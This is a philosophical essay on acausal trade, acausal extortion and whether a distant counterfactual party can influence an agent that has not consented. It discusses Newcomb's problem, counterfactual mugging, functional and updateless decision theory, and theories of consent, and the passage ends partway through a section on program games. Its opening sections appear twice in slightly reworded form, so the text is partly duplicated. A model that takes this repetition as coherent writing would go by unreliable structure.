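# Acausal trade and consent: whether a distant counterfactual party can influence an agent that does not agree to it

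## How agents with no contact could affect each other's choices

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between options when it is unsure what will follow from them. An agent here is anything that chooses based on beliefs and goals, such as a person, a government or a computer program. Agents usually affect one another's choices by cause and effect. For example, one sends a letter or builds a fence, and the other notices and reacts. Some decision theorists believe that if two agents can each work out how the other would reason, one's choice can also depend on the other's even though no signal ever passes between them. This dependence, which runs through reasoning, prediction or similarity, is called *acausal influence*.

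A *distant party* is an agent that cannot send anything to the deciding agent or receive anything from it, because it is too far away, lives in another possible world, or belongs to an outcome that did not happen. A *counterfactual party* is a distant party that exists only in a possible outcome that, as far as the deciding agent knows, did not happen. The *target* is the agent whose choice a distant party wants to change. A distant party might plan to reward targets that do what it wants, or to harm targets that do not. Decision theorists disagree about whether such plans could influence a target that never agreed to deal with the distant party, and the disagreement goes back to an old puzzle about prediction.

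### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with a fallible predictor. A player stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time, and who has since gone away, put the million in box B if she expected the player to take only that box and left it empty if she expected the player to take both.

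| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Nothing the player does now can change what is in box B, so the player's probability *p* that it is full is the same for both acts. Taking box B alone has an expected value of 1,000,000*p* dollars, and taking both boxes has an expected value of 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the causal decision theorist takes both.

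*Evidential decision theory* is the view that a person should choose the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. On this view, the probability that box B contains $1,000,000 changes with the player's choice, because a player who learns that she has left the $1,000 behind also learns that the predictor very probably foresaw it. Taking only box B has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. The evidential decision theorist therefore takes only box B.

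Both sides accept the story and calculate correctly. They disagree only about whether the player may treat her act as evidence about a box that it cannot affect. The disagreement arises even if the predictor is far from perfect, because with these prizes the evidential calculation favours leaving the $1,000 whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

### Choosing for every place where the reasoning runs

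There is an obvious worry about treating one's own acts as news. Suppose that an inherited lesion both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Standard evidential decision theorists refuse to smoke in this imaginary world, since smoking would be bad news about the lesion. But refusing cannot remove a lesion. (Some refined versions of the theory allow smoking, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, but the same refinements lead to taking both boxes.)

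Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the lesion and the predictor are different in kind. They imagine offering a causal decision theorist two binding commitments in advance. She would readily commit to taking only box B, provided that the commitment took effect before the prediction, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse to commit to never smoking, because that would do nothing for her health. So the two problems differ even by causal standards. The predictor, unlike the lesion, models the player's reasoning and acts on the result.

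Yudkowsky and Soares built *functional decision theory* on this difference. It is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. They compare the player and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, without any connection between them. A player who reasons this way takes box B alone, and she also smokes. For the same reason, she cooperates with an exact copy of herself in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

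*Updateless decision theory* is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made its observations. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might face. An updateless agent still reacts to what it sees, since its policy may be to do one thing on sunny days and another on wet ones, but it doesn't use what it has seen to re-evaluate the policy.

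Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dai asked the reader to imagine being a program with access to its own source code. The program receives an input, which stands for all its memories and perceptions, and returns an output, which is its decision. It considers every place in the world where the same program receives the same input, along with every computation that must give a matching answer, and chooses the output with the best overall result by its own preferences. The program never discards possibilities that its input seems to rule out, so it never updates in the ordinary sense. The theory got its name later. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai made an important repair in February 2010, changing the theory to compare entire policies instead of single acts.

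*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes two ideas that often appear together in this literature. The first is that an agent's choice logically determines what its copies and predictors will do. The second is that an agent should ignore its observations when it evaluates its policies. The paper defines functional decision theory to include both, but a person could accept either without the other. The distinction matters a lot when the distant party does not exist.

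### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described the simplest case of a counterfactual party asking for something. Omega, the usual name for a reliable predictor in these puzzles, tells a player that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. The player knows that Omega is honest, and her answer has no other consequences.

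Should she pay? Consider first how the matter looks before the toss. A player whose policy is to pay has an even chance of gaining $10,000 and an even chance of losing $100, so the policy is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

A player whose policy is to refuse gets nothing on heads and loses nothing on tails, so her policy is worth $0. Almost anyone choosing a policy at that stage would choose to pay.

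When Omega asks for the $100, the coin has already landed. Paying would cost the agent $100 for certain and refusing would cost nothing. The agent could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way.

Nesov set up the game to rule out self-interested reasons for paying. The player hears of it only after the toss, too late to sign a contract with a third party under which she would lose $1,000 if she refused Omega its $100. Such a contract would have given her a selfish reason to pay. She will never meet Omega again, so she has no reputation to protect. Nesov also asks the reader to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that practically no parallel branch of the universe contains a version of her who wins the $10,000.

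Causal decision theorists predictably refuse to pay. More surprisingly, evidential decision theorists also refuse, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes. In Newcomb's problem, the player has not seen inside box B, so her choice can still be evidence about its contents. In counterfactual mugging, she already knows how the coin fell, and paying does not make it any likelier that it fell the other way. Yet followers of both theories would have agreed to the deal beforehand. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* describes this as dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent endorses a plan and then declines to carry it out, despite having learned nothing that the plan had not allowed for.

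The updateless agent pays. Dai writes the case as a short program, with heads and tails reversed, in which the agent starts with $100. A policy of paying leaves it with either $0 or $10,100, depending on the coin, for an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing always leaves it with $100. The difference is again Nesov's $4,950. Dai adds that Omega's prediction need only depend strongly enough on the agent's policy. With these sums, paying is the better policy as long as it makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment.

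Readers of Nesov's post argued about whether the player has a reason to pay once the coin has landed tails. One of them imagined Omega arriving after heads to apologize that it would have handed over $10,000 if it hadn't worked out that the player would have refused to pay on tails. Anyone who heard that would wish they had been the sort of person who pays when asked, and someone who wants to be that sort of person had better pay when asked. Another reader replied that this was a different situation, because the chances are no longer even once the coin has landed tails, and handing over $100 doesn't change that. I think the reply is right about the facts but doesn't settle the disagreement.

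## How agents with no contact could affect each other's choices

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between options when it is unsure of their outcomes. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses based on beliefs and goals, such as a person, a government or a computer program. Agents usually affect one another's choices by cause and effect. For example, one sends a letter or builds a fence, and the other notices and reacts. Some decision theorists believe that if two agents can each work out how the other would reason, one's choice can also depend on the other's without any signal passing between them. This dependence through reasoning, prediction or similarity is called *acausal influence*.

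A *distant party* is an agent that can neither send anything to the deciding agent nor receive anything from it, because it is too far away, lives in another possible world, or belongs to an outcome that did not happen. A *counterfactual party* is a distant party that exists only in a way things could have gone but, as far as the deciding agent knows, did not. The *target* is the agent whose choice a distant party wants to change. A distant party might plan to reward targets that do what it wants, or to harm targets that do not. Decision theorists disagree about whether such plans could influence a target that never agreed to deal with that party, and the disagreement goes back to an old puzzle about prediction.

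### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version with a fallible predictor. A player can take two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already set up box B and gone away. She put $1,000,000 in it if she expected the player to take only box B, and nothing if she expected the player to take both.

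| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The player's choice cannot change what is in box B, so the player's probability *p* that the box is full is the same for both acts. Taking box B alone has an expected value of 1,000,000*p* dollars, and taking both boxes has an expected value of 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, so the causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

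*Evidential decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. A player who learns that she has left the $1,000 behind also learns that the predictor very probably foresaw it, so the probability that box B contains $1,000,000 differs between her two choices. Taking box B alone has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. The evidential decision theorist therefore takes only box B and receives $1,000,000 99% of the time.

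Both sides accept the setup and calculate correctly. They disagree about whether the player may treat her choice as evidence about what is in a box that her choice cannot affect. This disagreement arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these prizes, the evidential calculation favours leaving the $1,000 whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

### Choosing for every place where the reasoning runs

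There is an obvious worry about treating one's own acts as news. Suppose that a lesion both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Standard evidential decision theorists refuse to smoke in this imaginary world, since smoking would be bad news about the lesion. But refusing cannot remove a lesion. (Some refined versions of the theory allow smoking, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, but the same refinements lead to taking both boxes.)

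Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the lesion and the predictor are different in kind. They argue that even a causal decision theorist would treat the two problems differently if offered binding commitments in advance. She would gladly commit to taking only box B if the commitment took effect before the prediction, because it would make the predictor likely to fill the box. She would decline to commit to never smoking, because that would do nothing for her health. The predictor, unlike the lesion, models the player's reasoning and acts on the result.

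They built *functional decision theory* on this difference. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both will show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, even with no wire connecting them. A player who reasons this way takes only box B, and she also smokes. For the same reason, she cooperates with an exact copy of herself in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

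*Updateless decision theory* is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made its observations, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent might face. An updateless agent still responds to its observations, since its policy may be to do one thing on sunny days and another on wet ones, but it does not use them to re-evaluate the policy.

Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dai asked the reader to imagine being a program with access to its own source code. The program receives an input, which represents all its memories and perceptions, and returns an output, which is its decision. It considers every place in the world where the same program receives the same input, and every computation whose answer must match its own, then returns the output with the best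 overall result by its own preferences. It doesn't exclude a possibility just because the input seems to rule it out. The theory got its name later, and according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai made an important repair in February 2010 by changing it to compare entire policies instead of single acts.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two ideas that often appear together in this literature. The first is that an agent's choice logically determines what its copies will do. The second is that an agent should ignore its observations when evaluating its policies. The paper defines functional decision theory to include both, but a person could accept either without the other. The distinction matters a good deal when the distant party does not exist.

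### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the simplest case of a counterfactual party asking for something. Omega, the customary name for a reliable predictor in these puzzles, tells a player that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. The player knows that Omega is perfectly honest, and her answer has no other consequences.

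Should she pay? Before the toss, a player whose policy is to pay has an even chance of gaining $10,000 and an even chance of losing $100, so the policy is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

A player whose policy is to refuse gets nothing on heads and loses nothing on tails, so her policy is worth $0, and the choice looks easy at that stage.

The choice looks quite different once the coin has landed and Omega asks for the money. Paying costs $100 for certain, refusing costs nothing, and the $10,000 belongs to an outcome that did not happen.

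Nesov designed the game to rule out ordinary self-interested reasons for paying. The player hears of the game only after the toss, so she can't sign a contract beforehand with a third party under which she would lose $1,000 if she ever refused Omega its $100. Such a contract would make paying in her own interest. She will never meet Omega again, so she has no reputation to protect. Nesov also asks the reader to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that practically no parallel branch of the universe contains a luckier version of her who collects the prize.

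Causal decision theorists refuse to pay, and so do evidential decision theorists, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. In Newcomb's problem, the player had not seen inside box B, so her choice could still give her evidence about its contents. Here she already knows how the coin fell, so paying cannot make it more likely that it fell the other way. Yet followers of both theories would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand to pay. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency, because the agent endorses a plan and then declines to carry it out, despite having learned nothing that the plan had not allowed for.

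The updateless agent pays. Dai writes the case as a short program, with heads and tails swapped, in which the agent starts with $100. If its policy is to pay, it ends with $0 on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. Paying is therefore better by an average of $4,950, the same figure as Nesov's. Dai's argument also works with an imperfect predictor, as long as its predictions depend enough on the agent's policy. With these sums, paying is the better policy if it makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment.

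Readers of Nesov's post argued about whether the player has a reason to pay now. One imagined Omega apologizing that it would have given the player $10,000, but had simulated her and found that she would refuse to part with $100. Anyone who heard that, the reader argued, would wish to have been the sort of person who pays, and someone who wants to be that sort of person should pay when asked. Another reader replied that the situation is different once the coin has landed on the losing side, because the chances are no longer even and handing over $100 can't change the result. That is true of the coin, but the two readers still disagree about whether the player should judge her act by the odds she faces now or by the earlier odds, under which paying was a good policy.

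A further comment described a more everyday version of the case. Two lottery tickets remain at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. The householder is out, so his friend Bob buys one on his behalf. It loses, and Bob wants his $100 back. Several readers felt that the householder owes him the money, and the ticket was a good bet when Bob bought it. But repaying Bob is partly an investment in the friendship, and Bob might have handed over the prize even to a householder who wasn't going to repay him. Omega offers no friendship and gives the prize only to those who would pay, so the intuition about Bob lends only modest support to paying Omega.

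### Acausal trade

Omega wants money from the player and gives her nothing in the actual world. In other cases, both sides stand to gain. In *acausal trade*, each of two agents without causal contact does something the other values because it expects the other to do the same. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* fairly calls the idea speculative.

The entry on acausal trade at the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, describes two agents. One has goals that take a great deal of time to achieve, and the other has goals that take a great deal of space. Each is in a region of the universe rich in what the other needs, and nothing can pass between the regions. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent's local resources are worth 1 unit to itself and 10 units to the other. If both work for their own goals, each gets 1. If both work for the other's goals, each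 gets 10. If only one works for the other's goals, it gets 0 and the other gets 11.

No goods move between the agents' regions. Instead, each agent builds in its own region what its counterpart would have wanted there. Neither can check on the other, build a reputation or retaliate, so the exchange rests entirely on prediction. According to the Alignment Forum entry, an agent could not gain by letting a sufficiently good predictor commit itself and then backing out at the last moment, because the predictor would have foreseen this and would not have given.

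The idea behind acausal trade predates the term. In 1985 Douglas Hofstadter introduced superrationality, the idea that players who know they reason alike should choose what would be best if all of them chose it. In one of his examples, twenty players cannot communicate. If exactly one asks for a billion dollars, that player gets it, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Hofstadter concludes that each should ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody collects. Gary Drescher developed the idea further in *Good and Real* (2006), where an agent infers from its own conduct what similar agents will do. Acausal trade does not require the partners to be similar. They may have different goals and designs, and each may have to estimate the probability that the other exists. Who coined the term is unclear, but LessWrong's wiki had an entry for it, by Joshua Fox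 and others, in March 2012.

### Why causal decision theorists reject all of this

A causal decision theorist thinks that the whole enterprise rests on a mistake, and the reason is a serious one. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, states the view as a rule: choose acts that causally promote good outcomes, even when performing them indicates bad outcomes that they do not cause. In symbols, the value of an act *A* is

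U(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) · u(*A*, *K*), summed over every *K*.

Each *K* is one complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does, and u(*A*, *K*) is how good the result would be if the agent did *A* and that account were true. The agent may be unsure which account is true, but P(*K*) does not depend on *A*, so the agent may not change those probabilities according to which act it is considering. "Box B is full", "the coin landed tails" and "the agent in the other region will give" all belong to *K*. Once these are fixed, it is always the case that taking both boxes gains $1,000, paying Omega loses $100 and giving in the trade loses 1 unit. MacDermott and colleagues, who are not arguing for the causal view, grant that choosing an act for anything other than its effects seems "intuitively bizarre".

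The usual argument against taking both boxes is that people who leave the $1,000 behind end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so players can see that they will get $1,000 more by taking both. Most players who do so leave with only $1,000, but on the causal view that is because they found the second box empty and took all the money there was. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a game would be unfair if it paid people for *how* they decide, for instance for always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. They argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to *what* people decide, and anyone can take one box.

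Comparing winnings will not settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether to compare everyone who plays or only those who face the same boxes. A causal decision theorist agrees that she should bind herself in advance to take one box, or to pay Omega, if she hears of the game in time. But she denies that an unbound agent has any reason to act as though it had been bound. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes, as an unbound causal decision theorist would, and 31.2% chose one.

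If she is right, the distant parties in these cases give a target no reason to do anything, and the target can ignore them. If she is wrong, the cases raise the question of whether an agent has to agree to be affected. Newcomb's predictor filled the box or left it empty without consulting the player. Omega worked out what the player would do before the player had heard of the game, and would have paid or withheld $10,000 accordingly. The two traders each did their part on purpose, but neither ever received a proposal.

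## What it would mean to consent to distant influence

Whether a distant party can influence an agent that does not agree to it depends on what counts as influence and agreement, and people who discuss these cases use both words loosely.

### Four things a distant party might do

A distant party might model the target, as Omega did when it worked out whether the player would pay. Modelling requires information and computing power, but not the target's cooperation.

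The distant agent might also reward or punish the target. Since it cannot send the target anything, it has to act on something the target cares about elsewhere. For example, a trader whose goals take up a lot of space cares about regions it will never see, and whoever controls such a region can build what the trader wants there or tear it down. If the trader refuses to deal, the other agent may have less reason to do either, since *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists what the threatener gives up to carry out a threat among the factors that decide whether extortion is feasible. But the other agent would still be just as able to reward or punish the trader.

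The target's and the distant party's choices might also be correlated because the two reason alike. Neither has to agree to this. For example, two students who learned long division from the same book will get the same answer to a problem without having agreed to.

Finally, the distant party might change what the target does, so that the target acts differently than it would have if the distant party had planned something else. This influence must work partly through the target's own reasoning, so if any kind of distant influence requires consent, this kind does. Omega can model a player who would never pay, and it can withhold its $10,000 from her on heads, but it cannot get $100 out of her.

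### When a target's action depends on a distant party

The target cannot observe the distant party's policy, so it has to estimate it. Let *e* be the target's estimate, which might be a probability for each plan that the distant party could have, including having no plan or not existing. The target's policy π fixes an action π(*e*) for every estimate. The distant party can influence the target's action through this estimate only if

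π(*e*) ≠ π(*e*′) for some pair of estimates *e* and *e*′ that the target might form.

In other words, the policy must not be constant. A policy that meets this condition is *responsive*.

Suppose that a distant party wants the target to spend 10 units of its resources on some project. The target suspects that the distant party will destroy something worth 1,000 units to it if it refuses, and will leave it alone if it complies. If the target thinks that this threat is real with probability *c*, refusing has an expected cost of 1,000*c* and complying costs 10. A target that only wants to keep its expected losses down will comply whenever *c* is above 0.01. Other targets might have quite different policies:

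| Target | Thinks the threat is 0.5% likely | Thinks the threat is 2% likely | Responsive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Refuses | Spends 10 on the project | Yes |
| Steadfast | Refuses | Refuses | No |
| Defiant | Refuses | Spends 10 on sabotaging the project | Yes |
| Enthusiastic | Spends 10 on the project | Spends 10 on the project | No |

Responding to a threat isn't the same as complying with it. The enthusiastic target does everything the distant party wants, but would do so without the threat. The threat does change what the defiant target does, even though the distant party gets nothing it wants. A distant party that understood the defiant target could even exploit it by demanding the opposite of what the party wanted.

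A policy can also respond to some plans and not others. For example, an agent might give whenever it expects a trading partner to give, but ignore every threat.

A distant party can influence a target only if the target responds to its estimate of that party's policy and the estimate depends on what the policy really is. If the target would have formed the same estimate whatever the distant party planned, it is responding only to what it imagined. The distant party hasn't influenced it, even if the response leaves the target much worse off.

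The claim that a plan can influence only an agent whose policy responds to it is close to a definition. A plan changes what an agent does only if the agent would have acted differently under a different plan, and an agent with a constant policy would not have. No example could refute this, and it does not help an agent whose policy is already responsive. It would be more useful to know whether an agent can control how responsive it is, and whether it must be aware of the distant party to respond. It is also unclear whether responsiveness should be called consent.

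### Deciding to respond and being disposed to respond

In everyday speech, consenting usually means making a deliberate decision. A target that consented in this sense would think about the distant party, work out what it wanted, and decide to act accordingly. The two traders did something like this when each built what the other wanted.

If this is what consent means, a distant party can influence an agent that has not consented. A programmer might write a responsive policy into a program that never considers whether to have one. A person who grew up always keeping her side of a bargain might give as soon as she concludes that a distant partner would too, without asking whether she wants her actions to depend on such conclusions.

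Consent could instead mean having a standing disposition to respond, whether or not the agent chose it. This reading has some merit, because a predictor needs to know only how the target would act, not how it came to be that way. Schwarz describes Yudkowsky and Soares as judging a whole pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. By that standard, a player who takes one box out of habit does as well as one who does so after a week of thought, since the predictor fills the box for both.

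On this reading, influence requires consent only because "consents" is used to mean "has a responsive policy". This is a strange use of the word, since a person who frightens easily has not agreed to be frightened.

The two readings also differ over awareness. An agent cannot deliberately decide about a distant party without having thought of it, but can have a disposition long before then. The player was disposed to pay or refuse before she had heard of Omega, and Omega's prediction depended on that disposition. Still, she could not have handed over the $100 in response to Omega until she knew Omega was asking.

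A target that has never considered the distant party, even under a vague description, uses the same estimate whatever that party plans, so its action cannot vary with those plans. To be influenced, the target must represent the distant party in some way, though it need not do so consciously or notice that its action depends on that representation.

This might suggest that it is safest not to think about distant threats at all. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for readers distressed by the subject, gives "no" as its short answer to whether they should worry. It also lists several hypotheses for them to consider, including that acausal extortion is likely but thinking about it mostly makes a person more vulnerable.

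That hypothesis is reasonable but incomplete. A target forms different estimates by thinking, but those estimates don't force it to act differently. The steadfast target in the table understands the threat as well as the calculating one does and assigns it the same probabilities.

### Consent as permission

Moral philosophers, by contrast, usually use "consent" to mean giving permission, which releases another person from a duty. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger gives the example that taking someone's mug wrongs her unless she has agreed to lend it.

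A person can take a mug without its owner's permission. Similarly, a distant party could influence a target that has not given permission. If consent is read as permission, it affects whether the distant party wrongs the target but not whether the influence works.

It is unclear how a target could give permission to an agent it cannot contact. According to Bolinger, philosophers almost universally assume that consent must be intentional, but they disagree about whether it must also be communicated. Some think it is purely a state of mind. Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, defends this view with the case of two people who can communicate only by post. One writes to ask whether he can stay at the other's house. She reads the letter on Monday and posts a welcoming reply that evening, which he reads on Wednesday. Hurtig thinks it obvious that she consented on Monday and that her guest found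 out on Wednesday. He adds that a paralysed patient could consent to an operation without being able to tell the surgeon.

John Kleinig, whose view Hurtig attacks, holds that consent is a communicative act. If he is right, a target cannot consent to anything a distant party does, because no message can reach that party.

Bolinger also emphasises communication, for a practical reason. She imagines a world without consent, in which surgery is permissible only if the patient stably and autonomously wants it. Arnold asks Beth to operate on him. Even if he is sincere, he may discover during the operation that he was wrong about what he wanted, and then Beth will have seriously wronged him, so a careful surgeon might well decline. Consent solves this problem by letting Arnold take on the moral risk himself, but only if Beth can tell that he has done so. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent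 is ordinarily enough, even without the intention to consent. This doesn't help a distant party much, since it never observes any behaviour it could take as permission.

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, takes a middle position that fits distant parties better. He describes a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father can't reach him and doesn't want him to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim to the money. Renzo argues that this is real consent, though defective. The son doesn't know he has permission, and he may still owe his father an apology or an explanation. For full consent, the father must be in the right state of mind and the son must be sensitive to it, but nobody has to send a message.

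A good enough predictor might be sensitive to a target's state of mind without any contact, so on Renzo's account the two traders could perhaps consent fully to what they do together. Omega has a weaker claim to the player's consent. Bolinger notes that consent must come before the act it permits, but Omega acts on a forecast that the player *would* agree, before she has agreed to anything. Similarly, a neighbour who takes a woman's car because he is sure, on excellent evidence, that she would have said yes still doesn't have her permission.

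An agent that is merely disposed to respond has not given permission on any of these views, because it has neither formed the relevant state of mind nor communicated anything.

### Complying under threat

Now suppose that the target does agree, but only because it fears punishment. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, considers people who give consent without knowing what would happen if they refused. He defends what he calls the Subjective Principle, under which a person's consent is invalid if three things are true:

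- She believes, or gives some credence to the idea, that she would suffer a penalty for refusing.
- The penalty would be illegitimate, meaning that it would wrong her.
- This belief or credence causes her to consent.

Dougherty argues that consent has moral force only as an exercise of a person's free will, and that an imaginary penalty can constrain her will as much as a real one. A man ordered to dance at gunpoint is equally coerced whether or not the gun is loaded. But a player's consent to a steroids test is still valid even if she agrees only because her coach has legitimately threatened to drop her from the team if she refuses.

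The principle applies especially well to distant threats, because the target never finds out whether the threat is real. The calculating target gave up its 10 units because it thought there was a 2% chance of losing 1,000. If destroying what it values would wrong it, any permission it gave along the way is invalid, even if the distant party was bluffing.

This doesn't mean that every deal with a distant party is coerced. Omega owes the player nothing, so it doesn't wrong her by keeping its $10,000, and the principle doesn't invalidate her agreement to pay. Dougherty also doesn't apply the principle to proposals that attach benefits to consenting, so it can't settle the moral status of offers.

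One drawback of the principle, which Dougherty acknowledges, is that it ignores the interests of the person who receives the consent, who may not know that the other is afraid. If a harmless trader's partner mistakes it for an extortionist and consents out of fear, the consent is invalid even though the trader acted in good faith. Distant parties can never clear up such a mistake by asking, as people in contact often can. Anyone who thinks good faith should matter will therefore find the principle harsher here than in ordinary life. Dougherty says that his argument for the principle is not conclusive.

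If he is right, a target that complies with an illegitimate threat gives the distant party no valid permission, even if it decided to comply with great care. Whether it has consented at all depends partly on how the word is used, though the target loses its 10 units either way. Hurtig counts invalid consent as a kind of consent, just as an invalid argument is still an argument. On his usage the target has consented, but the distant party cannot appeal to this to excuse what it did. Kleinig thinks that invalid consent is no more consent than an invalid vote is a vote, which means that a distant party can influence a target that has not consented, by coercing it to comply.

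### Whether responding is a choice

Whether a target can avoid being influenced is separate from the moral question. Acausal extortion is the use of a distant threat to make a target comply. Someone on LessWrong asked for a strong argument that it cannot work. One reader replied that there is no objective answer, because it is "a choice you make". The reader added that people who act on thoughts about such extortion create an incentive for it, and would do better not to act on them.

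Whether a distant party's threat works depends on the target. A threat that has no effect on a steadfast target may work on a calculating one, so no argument about distant parties alone could show that their threats will fail. But given a target's policy, there is an objective fact about whether a particular threat would change what the target does, just as there is about whether a particular customer would pay $5 for a coffee.

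The person who had asked the question wanted to know whether people always have that option. There are two serious reasons for doubt.

An agent's choice about whether to consent is itself the output of some procedure, and if the procedure is fixed, so is the output. A program written to give in to threats will give in, however long it deliberates first, and a predictor that has read the code will know this in advance. It seems odd to say that such a program has a choice.

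A defender of the "choice" view can reply that a fixed output can still be a choice if it comes from weighing reasons. An accurate prediction of the target depends on what the target decides, so it would have been different if the target had decided differently. Functional decision theory also requires an agent only to choose *as if* it were setting its own procedure's output, not to step outside that procedure.

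This is a good defence of the word "choice", but it doesn't show that every target can refuse. The advice to ignore threats is one more input to the target's procedure, and some procedures don't take such advice into account. A person who hasn't settled how to make decisions is better placed than a finished program, since an argument she reads could still affect the policy she ends up with.

She also cannot escape prediction by first deliberating about what kind of policy to have, because a good predictor models that deliberation too. Only what she would finally do under each estimate matters. If she resolves to ignore all threats, but would abandon that resolution if she stood to lose 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000, her policy is responsive despite the resolution.

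The other reason for doubt is that an agent may already be disposed to respond without ever having chosen to be. For example, Horosphere, a LessWrong user who came to take one such threat seriously, first heard the argument for it and dismissed it on causal grounds, though with some unease. Then Horosphere learned about functional decision theory, "at which point it made sense". By this account, Horosphere recognized the danger only when it was too late to choose not to learn about the argument.

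Nobody in this case decided to be open to extortion. Horosphere changed their mind about decision theory, and people don't usually choose which arguments they find sound. This is a strong objection to saying that responsive targets have agreed to anything.

Even if people can't choose to stop believing in a distant party, they could still stop responding to it. A person can believe that the party might punish her for refusing, and refuse anyway. She wouldn't have to give up functional decision theory to do so, since Schwarz notes that it recommends exposing the blackmailer in one of his examples.

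Influence comes in degrees, even though a person may not be able to commit to refusing with complete certainty. Let *q*(*e*) be the probability that she complies when her estimate is *e*, and let *e*₀ be her estimate when she believes that nobody is threatening her. The difference *q*(*e*) − *q*(*e*₀) measures how much the threat changes what she does. If she would never comply unprompted but would comply under threat with probability 0.9, the difference is 0.9. If she can lower that probability to 0.02, the threat changes her action only one time in fifty. She did not choose to start at 0.9 and may never reach zero, but neither fact shows that she has to stay at 0.9.

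## The routes by which influence can run, and where each can be declined

A target that wants to be less responsive to a distant party has to know how that party's plans could affect its decisions. The target might run a model of the party, prove something about how the party will act, or follow a rule that the party also follows. Sometimes the two agents are alike, and their choices match without either learning anything about the other.

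### Simulation

Theorists study simulation with *program games*, in which each player submits a computer program and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems, explained these games in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). In his example, a prisoner's dilemma, each program either takes $1 for its own player or gives $3 to the other player. If both give, each player gets $3, and if both take, each gets $1. If only one gives, its player gets nothing and the other gets $4.

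Program games make acausal influence look easier than it would be, because their players can read each other's source code. A distant party can't send its code to anyone, so a target would have to use what it knows about the wider universe to work out how that party reasons.

An obvious program to submit would do the following:

1. Take the other program's code.
2. Run that code, with this program as its opponent.
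3. Give if the other program gives in that run, and take otherwise.

This program gives when it meets a program that always gives, and takes when it meets one that always takes. But when two copies meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever, so neither reaches step 3.

The regress doesn't start if only one side simulates the other. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega can simulate the player because she doesn't simulate Omega and only has to know the rule it follows.

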